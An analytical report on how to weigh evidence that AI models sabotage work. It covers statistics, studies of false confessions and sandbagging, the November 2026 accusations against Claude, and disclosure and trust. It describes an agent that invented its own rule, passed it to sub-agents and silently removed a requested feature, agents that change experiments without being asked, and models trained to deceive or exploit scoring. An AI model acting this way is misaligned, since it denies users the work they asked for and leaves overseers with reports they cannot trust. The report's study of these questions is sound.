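Suppose a developer states in a system card that a new model is about as good at kernel tasks as an older one. Suppose also that a tester gives both models 100 kernel tasks, and the older model passes 62. The tester wants to know how far below 62 the new model can score before the result contradicts the card.

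If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates and each model attempts *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.96 above it.

| | New model passes 60 | New model passes 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | −2 points | −17 points |
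| Standard error | √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.069 | √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.070 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 13.5 points | 13.6 points |
| 95% interval | About −16 to +12 | About −31 to −3 |

A score of 60 fits the disclosure, because the interval includes zero. It doesn't confirm that the models are equal, since the interval also includes a fall of 16 points, which a customer would notice. The tester would need about 730 tasks for each model to narrow the interval to 5 points either side.

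A score of 45 is hard to reconcile with "about equal", because the whole interval is below zero. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models attempted the same tasks, the tester can get a more precise estimate by counting the tasks that only one model passed. If the older model alone passed 25 tasks and the new model alone passed eight, the difference is still −17, but the interval narrows to about −28 to −6.

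Even this wouldn't prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, partly because the gap could be due to luck. If the models were equally capable, a gap of at least 17 points in either direction would still turn up about once in 60 such comparisons. Someone who tested 20 unrelated skills would have a better than one in four chance of finding at least one gap that large, and might publish only that one.

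A real gap can also have ordinary explanations. The developer may have tested different kernels, used more effort or measured an earlier snapshot. Training may have suppressed the skill more than the developer intended. The new model may give up early on this kind of task, so that its pass rate understates what it can do. If the new model also falls from about 62 to 45 on the controls, which are unrelated programming tasks, the likely cause is general, such as a wrong setting. If it does as well as the older model on them, the problem is specific to kernels.

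The developer in this example intended some limit and disclosed it. A pass rate can't show whether the developer knew the limit was much stricter than the card suggested. An internal test from before the release that found the same 17-point gap would be strong evidence that the developer had misled its customers.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Users often ask a model why it spoiled their work, and it sometimes produces a detailed admission. The model can reread the trace if it is still in the conversation. Beyond that, it mostly has to rely on what it learned in training about how AI systems behave. The user's accusation also suggests an answer.

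In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested how well models know their own behavior. They measured what 12 model configurations did in nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, and asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviors. They then compared the predictions with the results using a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

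| What the model saw and predicted | Correlation with its actual behavior |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; its own behavior | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions; its own behavior | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; the behavior of capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |

The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They seem to have had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and little special knowledge of their own tendencies. In one evaluation of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied between subjects.

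The study tested models' predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about confessions made after the fact. Models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A confession goes against that flattering tendency, which is a reason to believe it. But nobody was accusing the models when they made these predictions, and a model that abandons correct answers under pushback may well abandon a correct denial too.

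More direct evidence of false confessions comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked several models that nobody had trained to sandbag 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of them, including one about whether its makers had trained it to underperform on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six, and Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on none. When asked about other habits, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

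False confessions therefore seem much less common in some newer models, at least when the question is neutral. But Cooney and colleagues didn't ask Claude these questions, and angry users rarely phrase their questions neutrally.

They also questioned a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. It admitted to having a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It also falsely denied that anyone had trained it to exploit the scoring flaws, and falsely said it had a secret objective to take over the world. From this confession, investigators would have correctly suspected that something was wrong but been misled about what it was.

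A convincing explanation of a mistake isn't a sign of self-knowledge either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. That was perceptive, but when given the exam answers without context, it had matched only 23% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, while stating an average confidence of 88%. The study used only three exam answers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

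Software can't yet settle whether a confession is honest. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deceive, lie detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs.

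A confession can still be a useful lead. If the model admits that it never ran the benchmark, the user can check the trace for the run. The user can also falsely accuse the same model, in a new session, over work known to be sound. If it confesses to that as well, the original confession is very weak evidence. Neutral questions, such as what the model changed and how it tested the change, are more likely to produce answers the user can check.

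### Auditing code with a second model

We can interpret another model's audit for sabotage only if we know how often that model reports sabotage in code that has none, even if such an audit seems more objective than asking the suspected model. For example, MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reported that a developer who had Gemini Neon audit his projects said in November that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched".

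Suppose that 10 of 1,000 codebases contain sabotage. The auditor flags 90% of those and 30% of the clean ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

- It flags 9 of the 10 sabotaged codebases.
- It flags 297 of the 990 clean ones.
- It flags 306 in total, so 9/306, or about 3%, of the flagged codebases contain sabotage.

The flag raises the probability of sabotage only from 1% to 3% because sabotage is rare here, as real targets were in the earlier classifier example. A false positive rate of 30% is plausible, since it is close to what Shenoy and colleagues found for human auditors.

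The person running the audit usually doesn't know the false positive rate, and the wording of the request can raise it. Most large codebases contain slow functions, odd defaults and leftover experiments. A model told to "find where Claude sabotaged this" may be more likely to describe them as deliberate. If the wording pushes the false positive rate close to 100%, the model will flag almost every codebase, whether or not anyone sabotaged it.

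As a control, the tester should run the same audit blind on code of similar size, age and purpose from other models and from people. The tester should remove any author names, comments and version history that reveal who wrote the code, give the auditor the same neutral request each time, and randomize the order of the samples. Adding a few codebases with planted damage would show how much sabotage the auditor catches.

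Say the auditor flags 34 of 100 codebases that Claude worked on and 31 of 100 from the control group. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +16, so the audit provides no good evidence that Claude's code is worse. If the auditor flagged 60 of Claude's codebases and 31 from the control group, the interval would run from about 16 to 42 points, and Claude's code would clearly contain more of whatever the auditor was flagging.

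Finding real flaws in a model's work doesn't settle whether it sabotaged the task, because the flaws might come from carelessness. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson, Arbus, accepted that other agents can find mistakes in Claude's work. Removing a flagged line and measuring the result can show that the line did harm, such as slowing the program, but not why the model wrote it.

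### Evidence of deliberate sabotage

A good case for sabotage would begin with harm that other people can reproduce from the same files and instructions, which would make chance and most temporary faults unlikely explanations. The harm should also be confined to one subject. A model that mishandles data in cancer research, accounting and language model training is probably careless, but if it does so only in language model training, the failure needs a more specific explanation.

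These two findings aren't enough, because a trained-in limit would produce both. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model reports its results accurately. If the agent writes a slow kernel and reports its speed accurately, the user can see the problem and go elsewhere. Repeated false reports, always on the same subject and always hiding the same kind of damage, would be much harder to explain as a limit on ability. The trace should show that the model had the correct result in its context when it wrote the false one.

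An outsider can also test whether the harm depends on the stated purpose of the work. The tester gives the model the same kernel many times, describing it as part of a weather model in half the attempts and part of a language model in the other half. Suppose the model damages the code in 2 of 50 attempts with the weather description and 20 of 50 with the language model description. Inability can't easily explain the difference, because the programming task is identical. But the result wouldn't show who was responsible, since a silent safeguard triggered by the words "language model" could produce the same numbers.

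To establish responsibility for the harm, investigators would have to trace it to an instruction, to training or to the model's own reasoning. A hidden instruction to weaken certain answers would implicate the developer. So would training records showing that the developer had rewarded the model for doing damage and hiding it. Users can rarely get such evidence, so it would probably have to come from an employee, a court case or an evaluator with inside access.

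Evidence of sabotage might include a plan to spoil the work in the model's written reasoning, followed by the matching change to the code and a report that hides it. Investigators would also have to rule out instructions to do this from the developer, the user or a file the agent had read. If the same plan appeared in repeated attempts without any such instructions, and the damage stopped when investigators removed the apparent motive, they would have good grounds to conclude that the model sabotaged the work.

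## The November 2026 accusations against Claude

Between November 24 and 27, 2026, three developers publicly accused Claude of sabotaging their projects. Pietro Schirano made a general accusation about machine-learning research. A developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models, and Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, published details from its logs. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 about two weeks earlier and disclosed that it had limited some of the model's AI research skills in training, so many readers already had a possible motive in mind.

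### Schirano's claim about machine-learning research

On November 24, Schirano, a startup founder and former contract engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" and that Anthropic should be held accountable. Pearl notes that he meant machine-learning research. He had become so frustrated that he built DoNotSabotage, a skill (a set of instructions that an agent can load) that sends work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead of Claude. He wrote that when he confronted Claude, it would admit to a mistake without explaining it. The post got nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot.

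In the post, Schirano described his personal experience. As Pearl and MadRobot quote it, he didn't identify a project, a Claude model or a task that others could repeat. His time at Anthropic makes him an informed user, but he based the accusation on how the models behaved, not on anything he had seen inside the company.

The limit in Fable 5.2 could explain some of Schirano's trouble if he was using that model to write kernels or redesign a language model. It doesn't easily explain trouble at every stage, because much of a machine-learning project is ordinary programming, such as cleaning data and plotting results, which Anthropic says the limit didn't affect. Either he also ran into other problems, or the limit affected more than Anthropic disclosed.

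DoNotSabotage could have helped settle this, but it sends work away from Claude, which avoids the problem and leaves no results to compare. A version that gave every task to both Claude and Astra and saved the results would have been a reasonable test.

### Astropulse's two image models

Astropulse, who makes pixel art with AI, doubted Schirano's post at first and then tried the comparison himself, according to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. On November 27 he posted a side-by-side of two image models he had trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, or rounds of adjusting the model's weights, and built the other with Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. The model built with Claude produced worse images despite being trained for six times as many steps.

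An audit of the code reportedly found three faults:

- Claude had frozen the text conditioning, the part of the model that uses a written prompt to steer the picture, although Astropulse had told it not to. Training leaves a frozen part unchanged.
- It hadn't stored the text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each caption, so the program calculated them again at every step.
- It ran gradient accumulation four to six times per step. This technique adds up what the model learns from several small batches of images before adjusting the weights.

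The last two faults mainly waste time. Recalculating an embedding gives the same numbers as looking it up, so the model learns the same thing more slowly. Gradient accumulation also slows each step, but the step then uses more images, which shouldn't make the pictures worse unless the code was reusing the same images. Astropulse compared the models by steps rather than hours, so wasted time can't explain why Claude's model did worse.

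The frozen text conditioning could well explain it, but many developers freeze this part to save computation and preserve what it has already learned. Claude may have followed that common practice and ignored what Astropulse asked for. That would be a failure, but a known one, since Anthropic also found Claude ignoring explicit instructions in its own staff's work.

The instructions may also have conflicted. Stored embeddings stay correct only while the part that produces them stays fixed, so a developer who wants to train that part can't store its output. If the two instructions were about different parts of the model, they were compatible, and Claude may have confused the parts. We would need the original prompt and the code to find out.

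Other people would need more than that to interpret the comparison, including the version of Claude and both sets of code. They would need several training runs of each model, because two runs of the same code can produce different results. They would also need to know which agent went first. If Neon went second, Astropulse may have given it better instructions after seeing what went wrong with Claude.

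Astropulse then had Neon audit his other projects and concluded that Claude had damaged all of them. He reported that removing Claude's changes made inference (running the finished model) 1.6 times faster. This is his most useful evidence because other people with the code could measure it. Confirming the speedup would not show why Claude made the changes, though, and some of them may have been checks or logging that slowed inference. Having Claude audit code that Neon had written would be an easy comparison.

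Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved".

### Keeper's matching rules

Kozloski's accusation concerned a dating platform, not frontier AI development. The Keeper founder wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and "intentionally sabotaged our IQ estimation model", then published more details from the company's Claude and Slack logs. The logs show a long exchange in which Claude seemed to interfere with an engineer who was trying to let users match by race and skin tone, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report. Kozloski concluded that Claude had made its own moral rules and passed them off through the agents working under it.

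The logs provide more specific evidence than the other two accusations because they record a timestamped sequence of events. According to Pearl, the agent made itself a rule that contradicted what Keeper's employees had asked for. It seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal. Pearl adds that this assumes Kozloski's description is accurate. The company chose what to publish, and the complete trace could contain an instruction or discussion that changes how these events should be interpreted.

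The claim about IQ is weaker because the reported logs are mostly about race and skin tone. Estimating someone's intelligence from a dating profile is difficult, and most attempts would produce a poor model. To show that Claude had spoiled the work, Keeper would need to compare its model with one that a competent person or another AI had built from the same data.

A limit on AI research is an unlikely cause here, because Anthropic's limits concern language models and the chips that run them, not matching people on a dating site. Claude's training on ethical and legal questions is a more likely cause. Breunig observes that other complaints of sabotage involve privacy, copyright and regulation, where Claude falls back on its training unless the user specifies something else. An agent trained this way might treat a racial filter as discrimination.

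Some users were uneasy about what Kozloski was building, and one described it as a "race and iq based dating app". Their objection would be a good reason for Claude to refuse openly, but not to agree to add a feature and then secretly remove it. That would have left Keeper with a product that didn't do what the company thought it did.

### Anthropic's reply

Arbus, the Anthropic spokesperson, answered Schirano on November 25. He wrote that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time" and pointed to the limit Anthropic had trained into Fable 5.2. He also asked for more details and invited Schirano to call. Schirano apparently accepted, and they continued in private.

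As complaints spread, Arbus posted a longer reply on Friday, November 27. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote. He said that it sometimes makes mistakes, which other agents may find, but denied that this was sabotage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research for two days after Fable 5's release in June, and called this a mistake that the company had quickly fixed. Some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card. He wrote that the limit in Fable 5.2 affects what the model can do but doesn't covertly damage anyone's work.

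Arbus attributed some of the reports to overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He wrote that the behavior isn't specific to machine-learning research, and that Anthropic had also seen it in its own work and in models without the new training limits, including Opus 5.5. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules. He added that Anthropic is trying to reduce the behavior in future models and is "not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work".

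The denial is clear about what Anthropic did but less informative about what a model might do that no one trained it to do. A model could in principle learn to hide bad work because training rewarded results that looked good, and Arbus's statement about training would still be true in the sense he meant.

Arbus's first reply also left out Fable 5.2's visible fallback to Opus 5 on a few AI development topics, which weakens some answers at serving time. The fallback isn't the hidden interference that Schirano alleged, but Arbus's sentence would have been more accurate with the word "silently" in it.

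The point about screenshots is fair, but the old card is still good evidence that the company was once willing to weaken answers without a notice.

### How overcaution could explain the Keeper logs

During a long job, an agent produces far more text than its user does, including plans, notes and instructions for other agents. Suppose Keeper's agent wrote early on that it should avoid using skin tone. If it saved that remark in a file, it might later read it as a firm requirement of the project. If it copied the remark into the instructions for a second agent, the second agent couldn't tell whether the rule came from Keeper or from Claude. The second agent could then remove the race policy while correctly following its instructions. This would match Kozloski's complaint that Claude had passed its rules through other agents.

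Overcaution explains why an agent might keep following a rule after a direct request to drop it. It explains the missing report less well, since an agent can follow a rule stubbornly and still tell the user what it removed. The omission may have been innocent if a second agent removed the policy and the first wrote its summary from the original plan. Or the agent may have known about the removal and left it out of the summary, which would be sabotage by the model in the everyday sense, even if nobody at Anthropic wanted it.

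In Pearl's summary, Anthropic's position is that the two cases differ in intent, because the company designed the June safeguard to weaken answers, whereas in November Claude became confused by its own rules. This answers the accusation against the company but not the one against the model. For that, someone would have to read the trace around the removal and check whether the agent had the true state of the code in its context when it wrote its report.

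Keeper could also test the explanation directly by deleting every rule Claude had written for itself and giving the same request to an agent in a new session. If the policy then stayed in place, the old rules were probably the cause. If new agents kept removing it, the behavior more likely came from Claude's training, and "overcaution" would be the wrong word for it.

Arbus's advice to have Claude review its rules should help someone who suspects such rules exist. It helps less for a user in Keeper's position, who learns about the rule only after finding a feature missing. An agent that listed its rules in every report would be much safer to leave unsupervised.

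### Breunig's argument about proactive models

Breunig, who founded the startup Cmpnd, had run into similar trouble but came to a different conclusion. During unusual experiments, an offhand remark or a question meant for later could lead Claude to change many variables before the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and run the experiment again. This is particularly damaging in research because if an agent changes the training data, learning rate and model size all at once, researchers can't tell which change caused a worse result.

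He largely fixed the problem by writing a skill about scientific method. In it, he tells the agent to base its hypotheses on observations, run experiments that could confirm or refute them, and change one variable at a time. Breunig points out that software built for automated research usually includes similar instructions, which may be why its users seldom complain about silent changes.

The instructions worked, which suggests a habit rather than a trained-in limit. Breunig had similar problems with GPT, with the Chinese GLM models, and even with "abliterated" models, which have had their guardrails removed. This makes it less likely that the cause is specific to Anthropic or lies in safety training in general.

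A Claude user, Willison (2026), had described the same tendency in June in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, though he was mostly impressed by it. He asked Fable 5 why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left the computer for a few minutes. When he came back, the agent was opening windows in his browser and navigating to the faulty dialog, although he hadn't told it to use a browser. This kind of initiative saves time on a small bug, but an unrequested change can ruin the result of a training run that costs thousands of dollars.

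Breunig's explanation fits Astropulse's case fairly well, since freezing part of an image model is the kind of default choice a proactive agent might make. It fits Keeper's case less well, because the agent reportedly undid something the company had explicitly asked for. The explanation also rests on one person's experience, and a fix that worked on his experiments might not have worked on Schirano's.

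He didn't claim to have disproved the accusations. By November 27 he had seen screenshots and secondhand accounts but no full traces or reproducible experiments, and he considered silent or active sabotage unsubstantiated. He accepted that Fable 5.2 is weak in this area, and pointed to a benchmark of AI development on which it scores below GLM-5.3. That result doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic, which had promised only that Fable 5.2 would perform at the level of Opus 5.5. A score for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark would show whether the promise holds.

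### Why the critics had reason to be suspicious

Anthropic's conduct made the accusations plausible. In June it had hidden a safeguard from the people affected, and in November it had disclosed a limit on much the same kind of work. A developer who got strange results on a machine-learning project therefore had a specific reason to suspect Anthropic. Developers also couldn't check Anthropic's denial, because the company keeps its training records private and runs the models on servers that customers can't inspect. If it had added another hidden safeguard, users might have seen the same poor answers and read the same denial.

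Tim Sweeney, the head of the game company Epic, replied to Arbus that silently making a model worse at tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage. He considered openly disclosed refusals different, though still not good. Cornelißen (2026) rightly points out in *Claude-Sabotage* that Sweeney's reply is a judgment and adds no new evidence. His standard is still sensible, but the limit in Fable 5.2 doesn't fit neatly into either of his cases, because Anthropic disclosed it but users get no notice.

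Breunig answered "Why not both?" to the question of whether Anthropic limited these skills for safety or to hold back competitors. Evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other.

All this is better grounds for suspicion than for the accusation. Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard itself, on the day it released the model. To hide a second one, the company would have had to leave it out of the system card, deny it publicly and rely on every employee who knew about it to keep quiet, a few months after apologizing for the first. That is possible, but it would be a much worse deception than the one in June. The company's history also has little bearing on Keeper's complaint, because neither limit involved dating preferences.

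### An independent test

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, published *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), which Cornelißen calls the first measurement of the problem. The experiment used Claude Code with Opus 5.5 in 295 sessions and varied only the description of the work. In the first group of sessions, the prompt contained only the task. In the second, it added that the code would become training data for a new model, and in the third, it also said that no human would review the output.

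One task came from KernelBench, a set of problems that involve writing faster kernels. An answer counted as a success only if it compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. In the first run, on eight model architectures, the success rate fell from 92% with no added description to 69% with the full description, which seemed to support the accusers.

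The result was much less clear in a second run on 36 other architectures. The gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% interval from 25% worse to 11% better, so there may have been no difference. Results were also worse with the middle description than with the full one, which is hard to explain if the model holds back more when it has more reason to.

The 20-minute time limit makes the first run harder to interpret, because slow work can easily look like bad work. With the full description, 39% of sessions reached the limit, compared with 5% of the plain sessions. Seven of the sessions that ran out of time had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed the test.

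The other task was to find a planted bug in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Claude found the correct fix in all 81 sessions. With the full description, it needed more turns on average (5.7, up from 4.8) but took about the same amount of time. Because every session succeeded, this task was unlikely to reveal a difference in quality.

The extra effort was more consistent than any loss of quality. Claude wrote about a quarter more code when the prompt stated that nobody would review it, according to 虎嗅网. In a passage quoted in らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), the study concludes that this is "not sandbagging's signature", because Claude did more work in those sessions. That is reasonable evidence that Claude did not simply stop trying, but weaker evidence against sabotage, since spoiling code and hiding the damage could also take extra work. The study suggests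 that Claude may have been checking its work more carefully, but does not establish the cause.

The design also couldn't detect a safeguard or trained-in limit that applied to all AI development. Writing kernels and repairing a language model's training program are both AI development, whatever the prompt adds, so such a limit would lower the results in every group equally. Du tested only whether Claude behaves differently when told what its code is for, not whether Claude is worse at AI research than it should be.

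Cornelißen lists other gaps. The study didn't include Fable 5.2, the model with the disclosed limit, or any other company's models. All its tasks were related to AI, so the extra effort might come from the remark about human review rather than from building models. In the first kernel run, comments in the grading script also revealed what the study was about.

### The state of the evidence at the end of November

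No evidence published by November 29 showed that Anthropic had trained or instructed Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Du's study doesn't rule it out, because the interval in the larger run includes a substantial drop in quality and the study didn't test the model most under suspicion. The Keeper logs deserve the most attention. If they are complete and accurate, an agent overrode an explicit instruction and didn't report it, which is a serious fault whether or not it was sabotage.

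The people involved could settle much of this. Kozloski could release the full trace, including the instructions Claude gave other agents. Astropulse could publish both training programs, and Schirano could publish whatever he showed Arbus in private. Anyone with access to Fable 5.2 could run it on Du's tasks. Anthropic could publish how often overcaution occurs in each of its models, and how often the agent fails to mention the rule it was following.

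## How disclosure affects trust in AI companies

Anthropic disclosed the limit in Claude Fable 5.2 on the day it released the model, and two weeks later developers still accused the company of sabotage. Disclosure may do little for trust, or the accusations might have been worse without it. Surveys of public trust can't settle this because they measure opinions of AI companies without varying what the companies disclose.

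### Public trust in surveys

Anthropic (2026) published one of the largest surveys. YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over, online, in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The national sampling error is about 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the low figure.

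That question was about who should make decisions about AI. Someone could distrust AI companies with those decisions and still trust Claude to fix a spreadsheet, so rising use is poor evidence of rising trust. Many people seem to make a distinction like this. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% used AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, while 40% thought AI would make society worse. The Next Web (2026) reports that large majorities also lacked confidence in companies and the government to manage AI responsibly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November.

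National surveys are also too imprecise to show how people reacted to the disputes over Claude. Only 6% of Pew's respondents, or roughly 300 people, had used it, so the margin of error for Claude users is about 6 points. Hardly any of them would write code for AI chips. A week after Anthropic dropped its silent safeguard in June, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that only 51% of 1,690 US adults had heard of Claude.

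Politics can also greatly affect a company's reputation. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios (2026) links the change to the new administration and faster progress in AI. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026). Attitudes also differ between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more skepticism in North America and Europe than in Southeast Asia. Anyone attributing a difference in trust between two companies to their system cards would have to rule out many other causes.

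### Experiments on admitting weakness

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI system discloses doubt about its answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a first-person expression of doubt, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

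People can also overreact to errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the person. A company that publishes its failure rates could similarly lose customers to a rival that fails more often and publishes nothing.

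In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people and organizations that disclosed using AI were trusted less than those that didn't (*The Transparency Dilemma*, 2025). In one experiment, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. If AI companies face the same reaction, they will lose some trust by disclosing a model's limits, but less than if someone else exposes them.

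People's own predictions are less negative. In a poll by a reputation consultancy, 31% of respondents said that a company's transparency about its AI use didn't affect their trust, and 25% said it helped (Caliber's *What Companies Need to Know About AI’s Trust Problem*). But people may not know how they would react.

These results apply only loosely to AI companies. Expressing doubt about a single answer is quite different from explaining in a launch post that the developer deliberately limited a skill. The experiments also mostly involved brief encounters, while a customer may use Claude every day for a year and learn whether the developer's statements are accurate.

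Researchers could test this more directly, at low cost, by randomly giving people a launch post with or without a stated limit and then asking whether they trust the company. With about 900 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20% in the share who do. A third group could read the post without the limit, followed by a news story exposing the limit. Developers would be better subjects than the general public, and the models they chose to use afterward would be better evidence of trust than their survey answers.

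### Candor and outside checking

The usual argument for disclosure is that outsiders can check what a company publishes and will trust the company more if it passes. In June, somebody posted a link to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within an hour a commenter had quoted the paragraph about the silent safeguard. Anthropic backed down the next day. Users got a notice they would not otherwise have had, but the episode hardly improved Anthropic's reputation, because what outsiders found was bad.

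November was a better test because the launch post had already disclosed the limit. KIberblick compared X posts by Arbus, Anthropic's spokesperson, with the company's launch post and technical documentation. It confirmed that Anthropic had announced the limit and its exemptions, including for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). A skeptical outsider could therefore confirm part of Anthropic's defense without taking Arbus's word for it. KIberblick called the alleged sabotage unproven, but it also found the boundary of the limit unclear, and documents alone couldn't show whether the limit had affected ordinary work.

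AI companies argue that some evidence can't be made public. Anthropic gave METR confidential material on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to do so, and describes which important evidence METR couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows. Americans trust independent experts much more than AI companies, so this arrangement is probably worthwhile for Anthropic.

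### Whether candor is punished

A company that discloses more gives its critics more to quote. Kowalski covered Anthropic's denial in November under a headline that continued "Its Own Documents Show What Can Look Like It". The article's summary contrasted the denial with the 63% of research tests in which Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment. That comparison was possible only because Anthropic had published the figure. Simula's reviewers also based their sharpest criticisms on results that Anthropic had reported. Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable declines, so the problem wasn't limited to Anthropic, though a reader of the headline might think it was.

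Old disclosures can damage trust more than new ones. On November 27, the day the accusations peaked, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) presented the silent safeguard as current, more than five months after Anthropic had replaced it. The article called the interventions "undisclosed" but cited the document in which Anthropic had disclosed them. Anthropic's changelog records the replacement, but it is at the front of a long PDF, so people who see only a screenshot of page 13 will miss it.

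Still, most of the anger in June was about what Anthropic had done, and much of the rest was about too little candor. Interconnects complained that "the damaging part of the safety story" was in the system card and not the launch post. Goldman called the paragraph buried and summarized the critics' view as a basic expectation that a tool should do what the user asks or tell the user it won't. Publishing nothing also draws criticism, as Google found in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

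Companies do get punished for candor, mainly in headlines and screenshots. But Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that Anthropic would have fared worse if it had left the safeguard out of the card and an employee or a rival had later revealed it. A developer that expects never to be found out has less reason to be candid, so outside testing matters even for companies that publish a lot.

### Denials after a concealed limit

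Mowshowitz predicted in June that whenever output about machine learning looked strange, somebody would suspect sabotage, and thought Anthropic had made this worse by where it placed the disclosure and by presenting the policy as purely a safety measure. In November, strange results led developers to suspect sabotage, and Arbus had to admit that the June safeguard had been a mistake while denying that the company was still silently weakening answers.

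A denial does little to reduce a suspicion like this, because a guilty company would deny it too. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer thought there was a 1% chance that Anthropic was secretly weakening answers, and the events of June raised that estimate to 5%. If an innocent company would certainly deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial should lower the developer's estimate only to 4.8%.

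Suppose Anthropic published a test that outsiders could rerun, and that an honest company would always pass it while a dishonest one would pass 20% of the time. A pass would lower the estimated probability that Anthropic is dishonest from 5% to about 1%. Anthropic could therefore do more for its credibility by publishing a set of kernel tasks and scores than by posting on X.

The June safeguard probably wasn't the only reason people doubted Anthropic. Goldman notes that users had already complained in the spring about quiet changes to Claude Code. People also suspect companies with no such history. In 2023, many users were sure that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse, although no hidden limit had come to light beforehand. Some accusations would probably have appeared in November without the June safeguard, but it made them much easier to believe.

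### Whether customers left

Usage figures for June would be almost impossible to interpret, because any fall would mostly reflect Fable 5's suspension. Anthropic suspended the model for all users on June 12 because of the US export control order, two days after announcing the end of the silent safeguard, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was back by July 1, with a new classifier to block the jailbreak that led to the order (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

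Later in the summer, some customers wanted to rely less on Claude because of restrictions they could see. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said its users were looking to depend less on Claude partly because of safeguard interventions. Perla sells a way to switch models, so these users were not typical. Anthropic reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. Customers may still dislike a restriction that is disclosed, but they can complain about it specifically, and in this case the company responded.

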